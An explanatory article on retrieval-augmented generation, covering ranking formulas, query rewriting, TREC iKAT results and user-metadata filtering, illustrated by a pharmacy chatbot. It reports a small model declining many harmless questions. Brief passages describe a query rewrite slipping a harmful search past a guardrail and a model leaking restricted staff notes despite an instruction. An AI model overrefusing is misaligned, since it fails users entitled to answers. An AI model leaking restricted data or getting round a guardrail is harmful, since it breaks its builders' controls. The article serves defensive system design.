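# Retrieval-augmented generation as a means of making chatbots accurate, personal and safe

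## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and why was it expected to make chatbots safer?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for building chatbots and other systems that answer questions. The system searches a collection of documents for text relevant to the user's question, then gives that text and the question to a language model, which writes the answer. A language model is a program that has learned to continue text by training on a large amount of it, and it can answer many questions without a search. Builders add the search so that answers can draw on documents that weren't in the model's training data, such as a company's internal policies or last week's news, and so that users can check an answer against its source. Many chatbots also use facts about the user to choose documents, and rewrite the user's message before searching.

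The knowledge a model can use without consulting any document is called parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It is broad but unreliable. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When asked about Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, GPT-3 fluently but falsely described him as a former Go champion now working at Google. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

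Suppose a UK pharmacy runs a chatbot on its website. The chatbot searches a collection of documents, called its corpus, which contains medicine leaflets, advice pages and shop information. A user who is 24 weeks pregnant, according to the pharmacy's records, asks about ibuprofen and then types "can I take it for my back?" One leaflet advises against ibuprofen from 20 weeks of pregnancy unless a doctor prescribes it. Whether the user gets a good answer depends heavily on whether the model receives that advice.

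### From documents to an answer

Most of the work happens before a user asks a question. The builders cut each document into passages, often a paragraph long, which the system indexes and retrieves as units. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Collections have grown since. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), an entry in a public evaluation of RAG systems, describes an index of almost 922 million passages.

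Where a document is split can determine whether a passage makes sense on its own. For example, a leaflet could name ibuprofen in its title and warn two pages later "do not take it after week 20". If that warning becomes a separate passage, it no longer identifies the drug. Longer passages keep more of the context, but they also include irrelevant text and take up more of the model's input. An easy partial fix is to put the document's title at the start of every passage, as Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) did with Wikipedia articles in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*.

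The retriever is the component that ranks passages by how well they match a query. The older way of ranking counts shared words, and its usual formula is BM25, which grew out of search research in the 1970s and 1980s. For a query Q and a passage D, the score is a sum over the query's words t:

score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, D) · (k₁ + 1) / ( f(t, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / L) )

Here f(t, D) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |D| is the passage's length and L is the average passage length. The setting k₁ controls how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and b controls how much the formula penalizes long passages. IDF(t) gives rarer words more weight. It is usually ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. If the pharmacy has 10,000 passages, of which 8,000 contain "take"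 and 100 contain "ibuprofen", the weights are about 0.2 and 4.6, so "ibuprofen" counts roughly twenty times as much. The formula ignores word order and gives no credit for synonyms.

Embeddings are meant to deal with synonyms. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a piece of text, arranged so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Karpukhin and colleagues give the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which a passage about "the villain Sauron" answers. The words "bad guy" and "villain" have nothing in common for BM25, but their embeddings can lie close together. The system of Karpukhin and colleagues uses one network, E_Q, for questions and another, E_P, for passages. Each produces 768 numbers, and the match is their dot product:

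sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Training raises this value for a question paired with a passage that answers it, relative to the values for passages that don't. A passage's embedding does not depend on the question, so the builders can compute all the passage embeddings in advance. When a question arrives, the system embeds only the question and looks up the k nearest passages, where the builders choose k.

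It is not settled which way of ranking is better. In 2020 Karpukhin and colleagues tested both on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and found a right passage among the top 20 for 78.4% of questions with embeddings and 59.1% with BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, whose question writers had the passage in front of them and tended to reuse its words. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) put 500 questions to a fictional company's files while growing the collection from 1,144 to 511,959 documents. BM25 beat embeddings by 74.7 to 58.1 out of 100 at the smallest size and by 50.5 to 29.9 at full size. A third system, in which a language model opened and searched the files itself, led on the smallest collections but fell to 30.7 at full size. The test covered only one synthetic workplace and one compact embedding model, so it is weak evidence against embeddings in general,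 but it does count against assuming that the newer method is better.

Many builders use both methods. *TechRAG* (2026), a system for questions about technical literature, merges the two rankings by reciprocal rank fusion. A passage gets 1/(κ + rank) points from each list, and the system adds them up. With κ = 60, the value in the RMIT entry, a passage that comes third in both lists narrowly beats one that comes first in one and tenth in the other. TechRAG then uses another network to process the query together with each remaining passage and score the pair again. This is slower than comparing ready-made embeddings, but it detects finer matches.

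The last step is generation. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write it as

r = G(i ⊕ D_k ⊕ q)

where G is the language model, i is an instruction, D_k is the set of k retrieved passages, q is the user's question and r is the response. The sign ⊕ just means that a template joins the pieces into one text, the prompt. Their example of an instruction ends "You should only use the following documents." Without retrieval the formula shrinks to r = G(i′ ⊕ q), with a different instruction i′, and everything in the answer has to come from stored knowledge or from the question itself. Note that the model G is the same in both cases. Retrieval changes what the model reads, and the instruction to use only the documents is one more piece of text that the model may or may not follow.

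In newer systems, the model often runs the search itself, repeatedly. The agent in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) can issue a query, page through up to 1,000 ranked results and open the documents that look promising. D_k is then whatever the model has chosen to look at. With BM25 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the agent answered 83.1% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a test that takes many searches per question, and beat published agents that used embeddings. Part of that lead comes from the stronger model. With the older GPT-5, it scored 74.6%, barely ahead of a GPT-5 agent with embeddings at 73.0%. An earlier agent with GPT-5 and BM25 scored only 58.3%, so the settings and the depth of the search also mattered a good deal.

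### Where the conversation and the user come in

The formula takes q as given, which is a problem when the pharmacy's user asks "Can I take it for my back?", because the question contains neither "ibuprofen" nor "pregnant". BM25 would search for "take" and "back", and might return the page on how to take unused medicines back to the shop. Embeddings would probably retrieve something closer to back pain, but nothing in the message indicates the right drug or the user's pregnancy.

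Two additions fill the gap. Query reformulation is the rewriting of the user's message into one or more search queries, with the help of the conversation so far; here the result might be "ibuprofen for back pain at 24 weeks of pregnancy". In TechRAG, for instance, it is the rewritten query that the system embeds. The other addition is user metadata, the facts that the system holds about the user, such as age, country, permissions or health conditions. Metadata can enter at three points. It can supply words for the query, as the pregnancy does here. It can narrow the search, for example to UK leaflets or to documents that this user has permission to see. And the system can put it in the prompt, so that the model knows for whom it is writing. With h for the conversation and u for the metadata, the pipeline becomes

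q′ = rewrite(q, h, u), and then r = G(i ⊕ u ⊕ D_k(q′, u) ⊕ q)

A mistake in q′ or u changes which passages the model receives. If the rewrite omits the pregnancy, the retriever may return an accurate passage about ibuprofen and back pain in adults, and the model has no document indicating that anything is missing.

### From question answering to safe dialogue

Lewis and colleagues, then at Facebook, introduced the term in 2020. Their complaint about stored knowledge was that nobody can easily revise it or inspect it, and that models hallucinate. They paired a language model of 400 million parameters with the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues and trained the two together, leaving only the passage embeddings fixed. Their model also read the passages differently from today's chatbots. Given an input x, one of their two versions worked out how likely an answer y was with each passage z alone,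 then added up the results in proportion to the retriever's confidence:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

The pipeline in An and colleagues' formula instead puts all k passages into a single prompt, and it works with a model that was not trained jointly with the retriever.

The 2020 system answered single questions. Shuster and colleagues applied retrieval to conversation, which is harder because the retriever has to work from several turns of dialogue and the system needs material to keep the conversation going as well as single facts. They reported over 60% fewer hallucinated responses.

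Safety became an explicit goal alongside accuracy in 2022. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) named safety and factual grounding as the two key challenges for Google's LaMDA dialogue model, and they addressed each separately. For safety, they trained the model to rate its own candidate answers against a list of rules, and the system discarded those with poor ratings. For grounding, the model wrote a draft and then sent queries to a search tool to check it. In a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the model first wrote that she had inspired the painter Miró, who was active decades before her first solo shows. It searched for "Miró and Gascoigne", found no support, and replaced the claim with a statement from a museum page that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement.

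DeepMind's Sparrow combined search with safety rules. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) described it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They wanted the agent to be helpful, correct and harmless, so they gave it 23 rules and access to Google Search. Human raters saw the evidence next to each answer, and Sparrow was trained on their judgements of both the answers and rule-breaking. Sparrow could also use the earlier conversation to interpret a question. After a question about the astronauts on the space station, it worked out who "they" were in "What do they do up there?" before it searched. For factual questions, raters found the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. But the training did not reduce violations of the rule against medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected that one cause was the search, which often turned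 up convincing support for medical answers.

### Three meanings of "safe"

People who call a chatbot safe may mean that what it says is true, that it refuses harmful requests, or that its answer suits the person asking. An answer can easily meet some of these standards and fail another. For example, "Adults can take ibuprofen for back pain" is broadly true and answers a harmless question, but it is a bad answer for someone 24 weeks pregnant.

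The most direct argument for retrieval is that it should make answers more accurate. A model that has the leaflet in its prompt can copy the advice instead of recalling it, the pharmacy can replace the leaflet when the advice changes, and the user can read the source. For reasons like these, Lewis and colleagues expected RAG to hallucinate less and offer more control, and they suggested giving it a medical index.

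Retrieval was expected to make chatbots safer against harmful requests because a model that answers from documents its builders have kept free of dangerous material should have nothing dangerous to pass on. For example, a pharmacy's leaflets contain no instructions for forging a prescription. An and colleagues described this expectation and noted that there was little evidence for or against it. They then tested eleven models, most of which gave more harmful answers with retrieval than without it.

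Suitability is the newest of the three concerns, and neither LaMDA's rules nor An and colleagues' tests were designed around it. LaMDA's rules prohibited advice about medical issues and drugs for all users, so even a careful answer to the ibuprofen question would have broken one. An and colleagues did not vary the user, and they used questions that a model should not answer in either setting. Neither approach suits a pharmacy, because its users come for advice about drugs and the right advice differs between them. A system that has been given information about the pregnancy is expected to find the passage on pregnancy, and the model is then expected to adapt its answer.

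Judging whether retrieval works requires distinguishing a grounded answer from a true one. An answer is grounded if the retrieved passages support all its claims, but the passages can be wrong. If the pharmacy's corpus still holds a leaflet with withdrawn advice, a chatbot that repeats the advice faithfully gives a grounded but false answer. Lewis and colleagues in effect tested this with 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. Using Wikipedia as it stood in 2016, their system named the 2016 holders correctly 70% of the time and the 2018 holders 4% of the time. An answer can also be true but ungrounded. On Natural Questions, when none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, the system still produced it in 11.8% of cases, presumably from stored knowledge. Thoppilan and colleagues say that grounding "does not guarantee factual accuracy", but it lets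 readers judge an answer by its source. Much then depends on the source, and Glaese and colleagues did not examine whether Sparrow's sources were trustworthy.

The second distinction is between abstention and refusal, which both leave the user without an answer. The pharmacy's chatbot should abstain if asked whether ibuprofen mixes with a herbal remedy that no leaflet mentions, because the information is missing. It should refuse if asked how to fake symptoms to get codeine, even if it could answer well. Counting the two together can make a weak system look like a careful one. Glaese and colleagues point out that an agent that always replies "I can't answer that" is perfectly harmless but not very useful. An and colleagues found a milder case in Gemma-7B, a small Google model that seemed unusually safe with retrieval. When given 445 harmless questions along with Wikipedia passages, it declined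 to answer 22.2% of them, while no other model declined more than 4.7%. Some of Gemma's apparent safety came from being poor at getting answers out of documents.

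## How does rewriting the user's question decide what the model reads?

A retriever ranks passages only against the query, so a fact missing from the query can't affect the ranking. The pharmacy user's question, "can I take it for my back?", leaves out the drug and the pregnancy, so the rewriter has to add them.

BM25's arithmetic shows what each repair to the query does. Suppose the pharmacy's 10,000 passages include these three:

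- A: "Adults can take ibuprofen for back pain."
- B: "Do not take ibuprofen from 20 weeks of pregnancy unless a doctor prescribes it."
- C: "You can take unused medicines back to any of our shops."

If each passage is of average length and contains each word once, the fraction in the BM25 formula equals 1. A passage's score is then the sum of the IDF weights of the words it shares with the query. "Ibuprofen" still weighs 4.6 and "take" 0.2. Suppose also that 500 passages contain "back", 1,500 "pain", 600 "weeks" and 400 "pregnancy", which gives weights of 3.0, 1.9, 2.8 and 3.2. Leaving aside the number 24 and small words such as "can" and "for", the scores are:

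| Query | A (back pain) | B (pregnancy warning) | C (unused medicines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| can I take it for my back? | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| can I take ibuprofen for my back? | 7.8 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| can I take ibuprofen for my back pain? | 9.7 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| can I take ibuprofen for my back pain at 24 weeks of pregnancy? | 9.7 | 10.9 | 3.2 |

With the raw message, the advice on back pain ties with the page on returning medicines. Replacing "it" with "ibuprofen" breaks the tie, and adding "pain", which the user left unsaid, widens the gap. Both changes are correct, but the second puts the warning further behind passage A. Every passage that contains "take" and "ibuprofen" scores at least 4.8, and there could be a hundred of them, so a system that passes on only the top five may never show the model the warning. Adding the pregnancy from the user's profile puts the warning narrowly first. The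 number 24 doesn't help, because the warning contains "20", and 24 would instead raise the score of a passage about doses "in 24 hours".

### A public test with personal statements

Much of the evidence on rewriting queries for a particular user comes from the Interactive Knowledge Assistance Track (iKAT), part of the yearly Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. Each user in iKAT has a list of personal statements, such as "I am vegetarian". *TREC iKAT 2023* (Aliannejadi, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who ask about alternatives to cow's milk. Almond milk might suit Alice, a vegan who worries about the environment, but could harm Bob, who has diabetes, a nut allergy and lactose intolerance.

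For each message, a system has to pick out the relevant personal statements, rank passages from a collection of 117 million, and write a response that cites at least one passage. The first year's test had 25 conversations. NIST's assessors graded 26,159 passages for 176 of the users' messages, on a scale from 0 (fails to meet the need) to 4 (fully meets it), and gave only 179 passages the top grade.

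The main score is normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. If gᵢ is the grade of the passage in place i, then for the top five places

DCG@5 = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), and nDCG@5 = DCG@5 / (the highest DCG@5 that any ordering could reach)

A passage in first place counts in full and one in fifth place counts for about 39%. A perfect ranking scores 1. Researchers also report recall at 1,000, which is the share of the known relevant passages that appear anywhere in the top 1,000.

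The organizers also checked whether responses were grounded in the passages. In 2023 they had GPT-4 grade each response against its passages, from 0 for no connection to 3 for a response based directly on them that reflects them accurately. They tried several prompts and kept the one whose grades best matched their own hand-written labels. Aliannejadi, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues explain in *TREC iKAT 2024* that by the second year GPT-4o gave a yes or no instead. It also counted how many "nuggets", pieces of information that people had extracted from relevant passages, each response covered. The groundedness check doesn't take the user into account, so a response that recommends almond milk to Bob could get full marks if the passages recommend it too.

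Later editions moved closer to real use. *TREC iKAT 2025* (Aliannejadi, Lupart and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations in which a user reveals something that matters in a later conversation, and a live task in which each system talks to a simulated user. The simulator is a language model given five questions to get answered. It grades each reply from 0 to 5, moves to the next question if the grade is above 3, and otherwise complains and rephrases up to three times. The 2026 edition also used simulated users, and language models did the grading.

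### One query, several queries or a draft answer

The simplest method is to ask a language model for one self-contained query. In an easy case from *Investigating LLM Variability in Personalized Conversational Information Retrieval* (Lupart, van Dijk and colleagues, 2025), "How did it govern?" has only one correct rewrite, "How did the Ottoman Empire govern?" Personalized questions are harder because the model must judge which facts matter. For example, "Which one do you suggest for my mom?" becomes a question about Turkish souvenirs, "considering she has a collection of antique crystals and porcelains".

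The rewriter also needs to see enough of the conversation. Chang, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *CFDA & CLIP at TREC iKAT 2025*, removed a step that summarized earlier turns, because a summary may drop important details from a long conversation. Another team's entry in NIST's *Proceedings* for 2025 got slightly stronger results with the full history than with a running summary. Chang and colleagues also tried a small model trained for rewriting, but it could read only 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so it often lost part of the conversation. Its queries scored an nDCG@10 of 0.129, against 0.297 for simple prompting of GPT-4o mini.

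A system can also write several queries, each for a different part of what the user needs. For the pharmacy's user, these might be "ibuprofen for back pain", "ibuprofen after 20 weeks of pregnancy" and "pain relief in pregnancy". Lupart, Abbasiantaeb and Aliannejadi (2024), in *IRLab@iKAT24*, had GPT-4 write five queries per message, pooled the results, and re-ranked the pool against a single rewrite. This raised nDCG@5 to 0.521, from 0.507 with the single rewrite alone. nDCG over the whole ranking rose more, from 0.542 to 0.610, which suggests that the extra queries helped mostly by finding passages the single rewrite had missed. GPT-4's single rewrite also scored higher than a human-written one, which reached an nDCG@5 of 0.477 with the same retriever and re-ranker.

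Another method is to draft an answer and use it to search. A draft tends to contain the same words as a relevant passage, which suits BM25. In iKAT 2023, the four entries that drafted first ranked highest among the fully automatic entries. The best had GPT-4 write an answer, turn it into five queries, and write a final response from the passages retrieved. It scored an nDCG@5 of 0.440. The other three used a LLaMA model and scored between 0.230 and 0.311, while the best entry that retrieved first scored 0.221.

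Aliannejadi and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that the model's stored knowledge gives retrieval a better starting point. The comparison is loose, because the four entries came from only two teams and the winner used a stronger model than most other entries. One entry that retrieved first, but used human-written queries, reached 0.426, so good queries may help nearly as much as a draft.

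Drafting an answer before searching also brings back the problem that retrieval was meant to solve. If the draft is "Yes, ibuprofen is suitable for back pain", the search will look for passages that resemble it, and the pregnancy warning does not resemble it. Chang and colleagues left draft answers out of one of their rewriting methods because the drafts often moved the query away from what the user meant.

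### Merging the lists

Each query produces its own ranked list, and the system has to combine the lists. With reciprocal rank fusion, a passage's score is the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over the lists that contain it. A passage ranked third in two lists scores 0.0317, while one ranked first in one list and tenth in the other scores 0.0307, so the passage that both lists rank high narrowly wins.

The preference for agreement is stronger than it looks. A passage ranked 60th in both lists scores 2/120 = 0.0167, slightly more than the 1/61 = 0.0164 for a passage that is first in one list and missing from the other. This can push warnings down the ranking. Suppose the system merges the results for "ibuprofen for back pain" with those for "ibuprofen at 24 weeks of pregnancy", and the warning is first in the pregnancy list but missing from the other. Dozens of middling passages about ibuprofen that appear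 in both lists could rank above it.

In *RALI@TREC iKAT 2024*, Hui, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue for merging out of the opposite concern, that a personalized query can bring in passages that match only the personal details. The souvenir query, for example, could rank pages about crystal and porcelain highly even if they have nothing to do with Turkey. A page that also ranks well for the plain query is more likely to be about Turkish souvenirs. The team retrieved one list each for a plain rewrite, the same rewrite with a draft answer attached, and a personalized rewrite, then merged the three using a weighted sum of BM25 scores instead of ranks. After re-ranking, the merged list scored an nDCG@5 of 0.511, against 0.404 for a human rewrite with the same retriever and re-ranker.

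Merging doesn't always help. When Chang and colleagues fused the lists from two rewriting methods on iKAT 2024, nDCG@10 was 0.223, well below the roughly 0.32 that each method scored alone. A re-ranker raised both the fused list and the better single rewrite to 0.443, so the improvement seems to have come mostly from re-ranking. The fused list did place the first relevant passage somewhat higher on average.

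### Does more personal context help?

Giving a rewriter more information about the user may not improve its results. An early hint of this came from a team in iKAT 2023 that submitted two nearly identical entries. The one that used two automatically chosen personal statements scored an nDCG@5 of 0.105, compared with 0.147 for the one that used none.

Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Personal Textual Knowledge for Personalized Conversational Information Retrieval*, tested this more systematically with GPT-3.5 as the rewriter. With BM25 on all 176 judged messages, nDCG@3 was highest with no personal statements (0.212), followed by the statements that human annotators had marked as relevant (0.197) and the full list (0.192). With embeddings, the human-selected statements scored highest (0.160), followed by the full list (0.153) and no statements (0.143). A likely reason is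 that BM25 counts every added word, so irrelevant facts bring in irrelevant passages.

They also looked at 67 messages for which personal statements could improve the search. BM25 now did best when the rewriter received the statements that had improved the results, scoring 0.168 against 0.154 without statements. This result is partly circular, because they chose both the messages and the statements using relevance grades, which a working chatbot doesn't have.

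In their 2025 reproduction, Lupart and colleagues found that the main result didn't hold up. The original study had run each experiment once, and they noticed that identical runs could differ by several percentage points because the model words its rewrites differently each time. They ran each version five times. With GPT-3.5 and no personal statements, BM25 averaged 0.163 instead of 0.212, and the human-chosen statements gave 0.178. They then repeated the tests with GPT-4o mini and added the 2024 conversations. With BM25, the averages were:

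| Personal statements in the rewrite | 2023 nDCG@3 | 2023 recall | 2024 nDCG@3 | 2024 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.210 | 0.471 | 0.369 | 0.643 |
| All | 0.212 | 0.475 | 0.356 | 0.624 |
| Chosen by people | 0.216 | 0.480 | 0.364 | 0.655 |
| Model chooses, then rewrites | 0.211 | 0.467 | 0.360 | 0.636 |
| Model does both in one step | 0.185 | 0.396 | 0.300 | 0.572 |

The nDCG figures in the first four rows differ by no more than the normal variation between runs. Recall varies less, and it was about 0.01 higher in both years when a person chose the statements than when none were used, a statistically significant difference. Lupart and colleagues conclude that personal statements help. The results support this, but the gain is small and depends on a person choosing the statements. When the model chose them, recall was slightly lower than with none. The one-step method did much worse,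 even though it received the same statements as the "all" version and differed mainly in its instructions, so the wording of the prompt probably matters more here than the personal facts.

A relevant personal statement may still help more than the averages suggest. Only 63 of the 176 messages in 2023 had one, and if the whole gain in recall came from those messages, it would average about 0.025 per message. Results also depended on which model rewrote the question. The smallest open models that Lupart and colleagues tried, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, did poorly and got worse when the prompt included worked examples, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model slightly beat GPT-4o mini on recall.

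The test can also underrate an unusual rewrite that finds passages nobody has graded. Nobody can grade all 117 million passages, so assessors grade those that the participating systems ranked highly, and the scoring treats the rest as irrelevant. In their 2024 entry, Hui and colleagues took a question about the DASH diet and added the full name, "Dietary Approaches to Stop Hypertension". This should help a word-matching search, but nDCG@10 fell from 0.529 to 0.294. Assessors had graded 14 of the top 20 passages for the original query and only 5 for the longer one. Because ungraded passages can lower a score, small differences between methods deserve little weight.

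### Adding less, or letting the retriever choose

Two papers from October 2026 try to use personal facts without adding clutter. In *Faithful Query Resolution for Conversational Search*, Zerhoudi, Kostric and Mitrović (2026) observe that a rewriter can invent a purpose. Given "I mean black garlic", it might search for "how to use black garlic in gourmet cooking", although the user never mentioned cooking. Their rewriter replaces only references such as "it" and leaves the other words unchanged.

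On the 2023 conversations, this faithful query scored an nDCG@10 of 0.231, against 0.221 for an earlier rewriter that combined more context. But its recall was much lower, at 0.448 against 0.581. Zerhoudi and colleagues then added other versions of the query and merged the result lists, giving double weight to the list from the faithful query. Recall rose to 0.519 and nDCG@10 hardly changed. With simulated users in 2026, the combination had the best retrieval of the team's five entries, with an nDCG@5 of 0.534 against 0.507 for the next best.

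A faithful query isn't necessarily safe. For the pharmacy's user it would be "can I take ibuprofen for my back?", and in the example above the warning scores three points lower than the general advice for that query. One of the additional queries would have to mention the pregnancy, and the faithful query's double weight would then make it harder for the warning to rank first.

Hui, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *RALI@iKAT 2026*, replace the written query with a single embedding of the conversation and the whole profile, which the system compares with the passage embeddings. They trained the encoder on 280 graded messages from earlier years to produce embeddings close to those of relevant passages and of a human rewrite. On 44 other messages, it scored an nDCG@3 of 0.331 with the full profile and 0.320 with only the relevant statements, so including the irrelevant ones did not visibly hurt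 retrieval. The encoder scored 0.290 before the training on personal profiles, and a human rewrite scored 0.363.

They also examined which words influenced the embedding for one message, "Is it suitable for me?", which asked about double cleansing, a way of washing the face. The user had thirteen personal statements, of which those on makeup and dry skin were relevant. Words about skin had a strong influence, while those about travel, work and water intake had little. This is encouraging, but it is one example, and 44 messages is a small test. The method also makes safety problems harder to spot. A developer who reads "ibuprofen for back pain" in a log can see that the pregnancy is missing, but can't spot such an omission by reading an embedding.

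In both teams' results, better retrieval did not lead to better conversations. Zerhoudi and colleagues' best retriever scored 3.61 out of 5 for user satisfaction, while their worst scored 3.77. Hui and colleagues raised nDCG@5 from 0.557 to 0.580 by adding BM25 and a re-ranker, but the trustworthiness rating fell from 3.68 to 3.41. The users and judges were language models and the differences are small, so these results don't establish that better retrieval makes answers worse, but they do mean that a retrieval score is a poor substitute for checking the answer.

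### How a rewrite can make an answer less safe

Rewriting a message into a short, clear query can remove a warning sign that looks like clutter. Suppose the user had written "can I take it for my back? the pain comes in waves", and the pharmacy has an advice page that lists such pain as a possible sign of early labor. A search for "ibuprofen for back pain at 24 weeks of pregnancy" finds the warning about ibuprofen but may miss the page about labor, which matters more. The original message still goes into the prompt, so the model might still recognize the sign, but only from its stored knowledge. The mistake would hardly affect the iKAT scores, since nDCG treats a missing warning like any other missing passage of the same grade. One precaution is to search for warning signs and health conditions separately and reserve places in the prompt for the best results, so that other passages in a merged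 list don't displace them.

A rewriter can also add something the user never said. If the conversation has covered both ibuprofen and paracetamol, "it" in the user's question could mean either. If the rewriter guesses wrong, the system will retrieve accurate passages about the wrong drug, and the answer can be fully grounded in them. Profiles can also cause errors, because a record may be out of date or the question may be about someone else. If a pregnant user asks whether her husband can take ibuprofen, her pregnancy doesn't belong in the query. Adding facts from stored past conversations carries the same risk. It is unclear how often rewriters make such additions. Zerhoudi and colleagues saw examples of the problem but did not count them.

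Asking a clarifying question, such as "do you mean the ibuprofen?", would settle many of these cases, but the 2026 systems weren't good at it. Judges rated them on "mixed initiative", which includes asking such questions. The entries from Zerhoudi and colleagues scored between 1.57 and 1.75 out of 5. Their prompt favored answering once evidence was available and discouraged asking two clarifying questions in a row. Hui and colleagues built no mechanism for asking them, and their entries scored between 2.52 and 3.00.

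Finally, a rewrite can turn a vague message into a precise request. After a conversation about codeine, a user might ask "how do people get the stronger ones?" This could be a question about what to ask a doctor. If the rewriter produces "how to get codeine without a prescription", the retriever will search for that. A pharmacy's leaflets are unlikely to contain an answer, but the open web may. A guardrail, a separate classifier that checks text for unsafe content, may let the search through if it reads only the original message. If it reads only the rewrite, it may block a user who meant no harm. It needs the message, the rewrite and the conversation to tell whether the dangerous part came from the user or the rewriter. Some researchers instead train search agents to avoid writing harmful queries.

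## How is information about the user used to choose documents and shape answers?

Besides rewriting the query, a system can use facts about the user to filter the documents or reorder the results, or it can include those facts in the prompt. Some of these uses are much more reliable than others.

| Use of the metadata | Example | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Hard filter | Search only UK documents | No passage labeled for another country reaches the model |
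| Ranking signal | Give passages on pregnancy a higher score | Nothing about any particular passage, only better odds |
| Text in the prompt | "The user is 24 weeks pregnant" | The model receives the fact, but may ignore or misuse it |

Hard filters suit facts with clear boundaries, such as permissions, country, age group and product version. The builders label each passage, and the search system drops any passage whose labels don't fit the user. The filter is reliable only if the labels and the user's record are correct. If a UK leaflet has no country label, a strict filter drops it even for UK users, who get no sign that anything is missing.

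Preferences and expertise work better as ranking signals, because a wrong guess then does less damage. If the system mistakes a nurse for a layperson, a technical guide moves down the list but stays on it. Prompt text is the least strict of the three methods, but only it lets the model explain how a fact about the user affects the answer.

### Which advice on ibuprofen applies?

For the pharmacy's user, the country filter selects UK guidance and leaves out sources such as the fact sheet from MotherToBaby, a US information service. The current UK advice, on the NHS's *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)* page (last reviewed in August 2025), is to avoid ibuprofen during pregnancy unless a doctor or pharmacist advises it, and paracetamol is usually the best choice. The same page also gives the ordinary adult dose, which suits most users, alongside the pregnancy advice that matters for this user.

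The NHS wording covers the whole pregnancy, while the pharmacy's leaflet gives a threshold of 20 weeks, which matches a June 2023 notice from the UK medicines regulator, *Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs)*, about the group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. The regulator advises against taking them by mouth from week 20 unless a health professional recommends it, and rules them out from week 28. At 24 weeks, the NHS wording and the leaflet give the same practical advice, which is not to take ibuprofen without asking, but four weeks later the stricter passage applies. The system should therefore store the due date and calculate the week from it, because a record of "24 weeks pregnant" is out of date within days.

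Filters on date and product also matter. According to an older NHS page, *Pregnancy, breastfeeding and fertility while taking or using ibuprofen*, which was due for review in November 2024, a course of up to three days may be OK, depending on the stage of pregnancy. Nurofen Plus, which combines ibuprofen with codeine, is covered by a separate NHS page. According to that page, *Pregnancy, breastfeeding and fertility while taking ibuprofen and codeine*, a short course could be taken up to 20 weeks. Both pages would closely match a query about ibuprofen in pregnancy, and a retriever that compares only text has no basis for ranking them below the current advice.

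Pregnancy is a poor filter because a system that searched only passages labeled "pregnancy" would miss general pages on back pain, including any that list symptoms needing urgent care. Using pregnancy as a ranking signal keeps those pages but doesn't guarantee that the ibuprofen warning will be in the top five. To include the warning every time, a builder can add a rule that fetches it, regardless of its score, whenever a pregnant user's question concerns ibuprofen.

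### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose the pharmacy belongs to a chain with shops in the United States, and all the shops share one corpus. A search for "ibuprofen for back pain at 24 weeks of pregnancy" returns five passages, four of them American. If the system applies the country filter after the search, it discards those four and gives the model one passage. If it applies the filter first, it ranks only the UK passages and returns the best five. This could change the answer, because the one UK passage left after filtering might be the advice on Nurofen Plus, with the right NHS passage just outside the original top five.

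Some builders retrieve extra passages to make up for those the filter removes. If one result in five is from the UK, retrieving 25 will leave about five, but the share varies unpredictably between queries. Filtering before the search always fills the five places if the corpus has at least five UK passages, although the last of them may have little to do with the question. Filtering first can be harder to do quickly, because many embedding indexes find close matches by moving from one passage to similar ones, and a filter that excludes most of the corpus can remove the passages that lead to those matches. A separate index for each country avoids this problem.

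### Why an instruction can't enforce permissions

The chain's corpus might also contain notes for staff on how to spot a forged prescription. If the search system withholds these notes from customers, no wording of a question can get them out of the model's prompt. A builder could instead let the search return the notes to anyone and tell the model, "Do not show staff notes to customers." But the notes would then be in the prompt, and despite the instruction the model might quote them, paraphrase them or inadvertently reveal their contents when answering a question.

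*LaMP*, a set of tests for personalized language models by Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, uses a search function R(q, P_u, k), where q is the query, P_u is the profile of user u, and k is the number of entries to return. Because the function searches only P_u, it can't return another person's entries, whatever the query. They designed it for personalization, not security, but an access filter works the same way.

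The system has to take the user's identity from the login, since anyone can type "I'm the pharmacist". When the model runs its own searches, the system must apply the user's permissions to each search and each document the model opens, and the model must not be able to change those permissions. When the system saves a model's summary of a restricted staff note, it must keep the note's restriction, or a later search can return the contents to a customer.

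### How memory works

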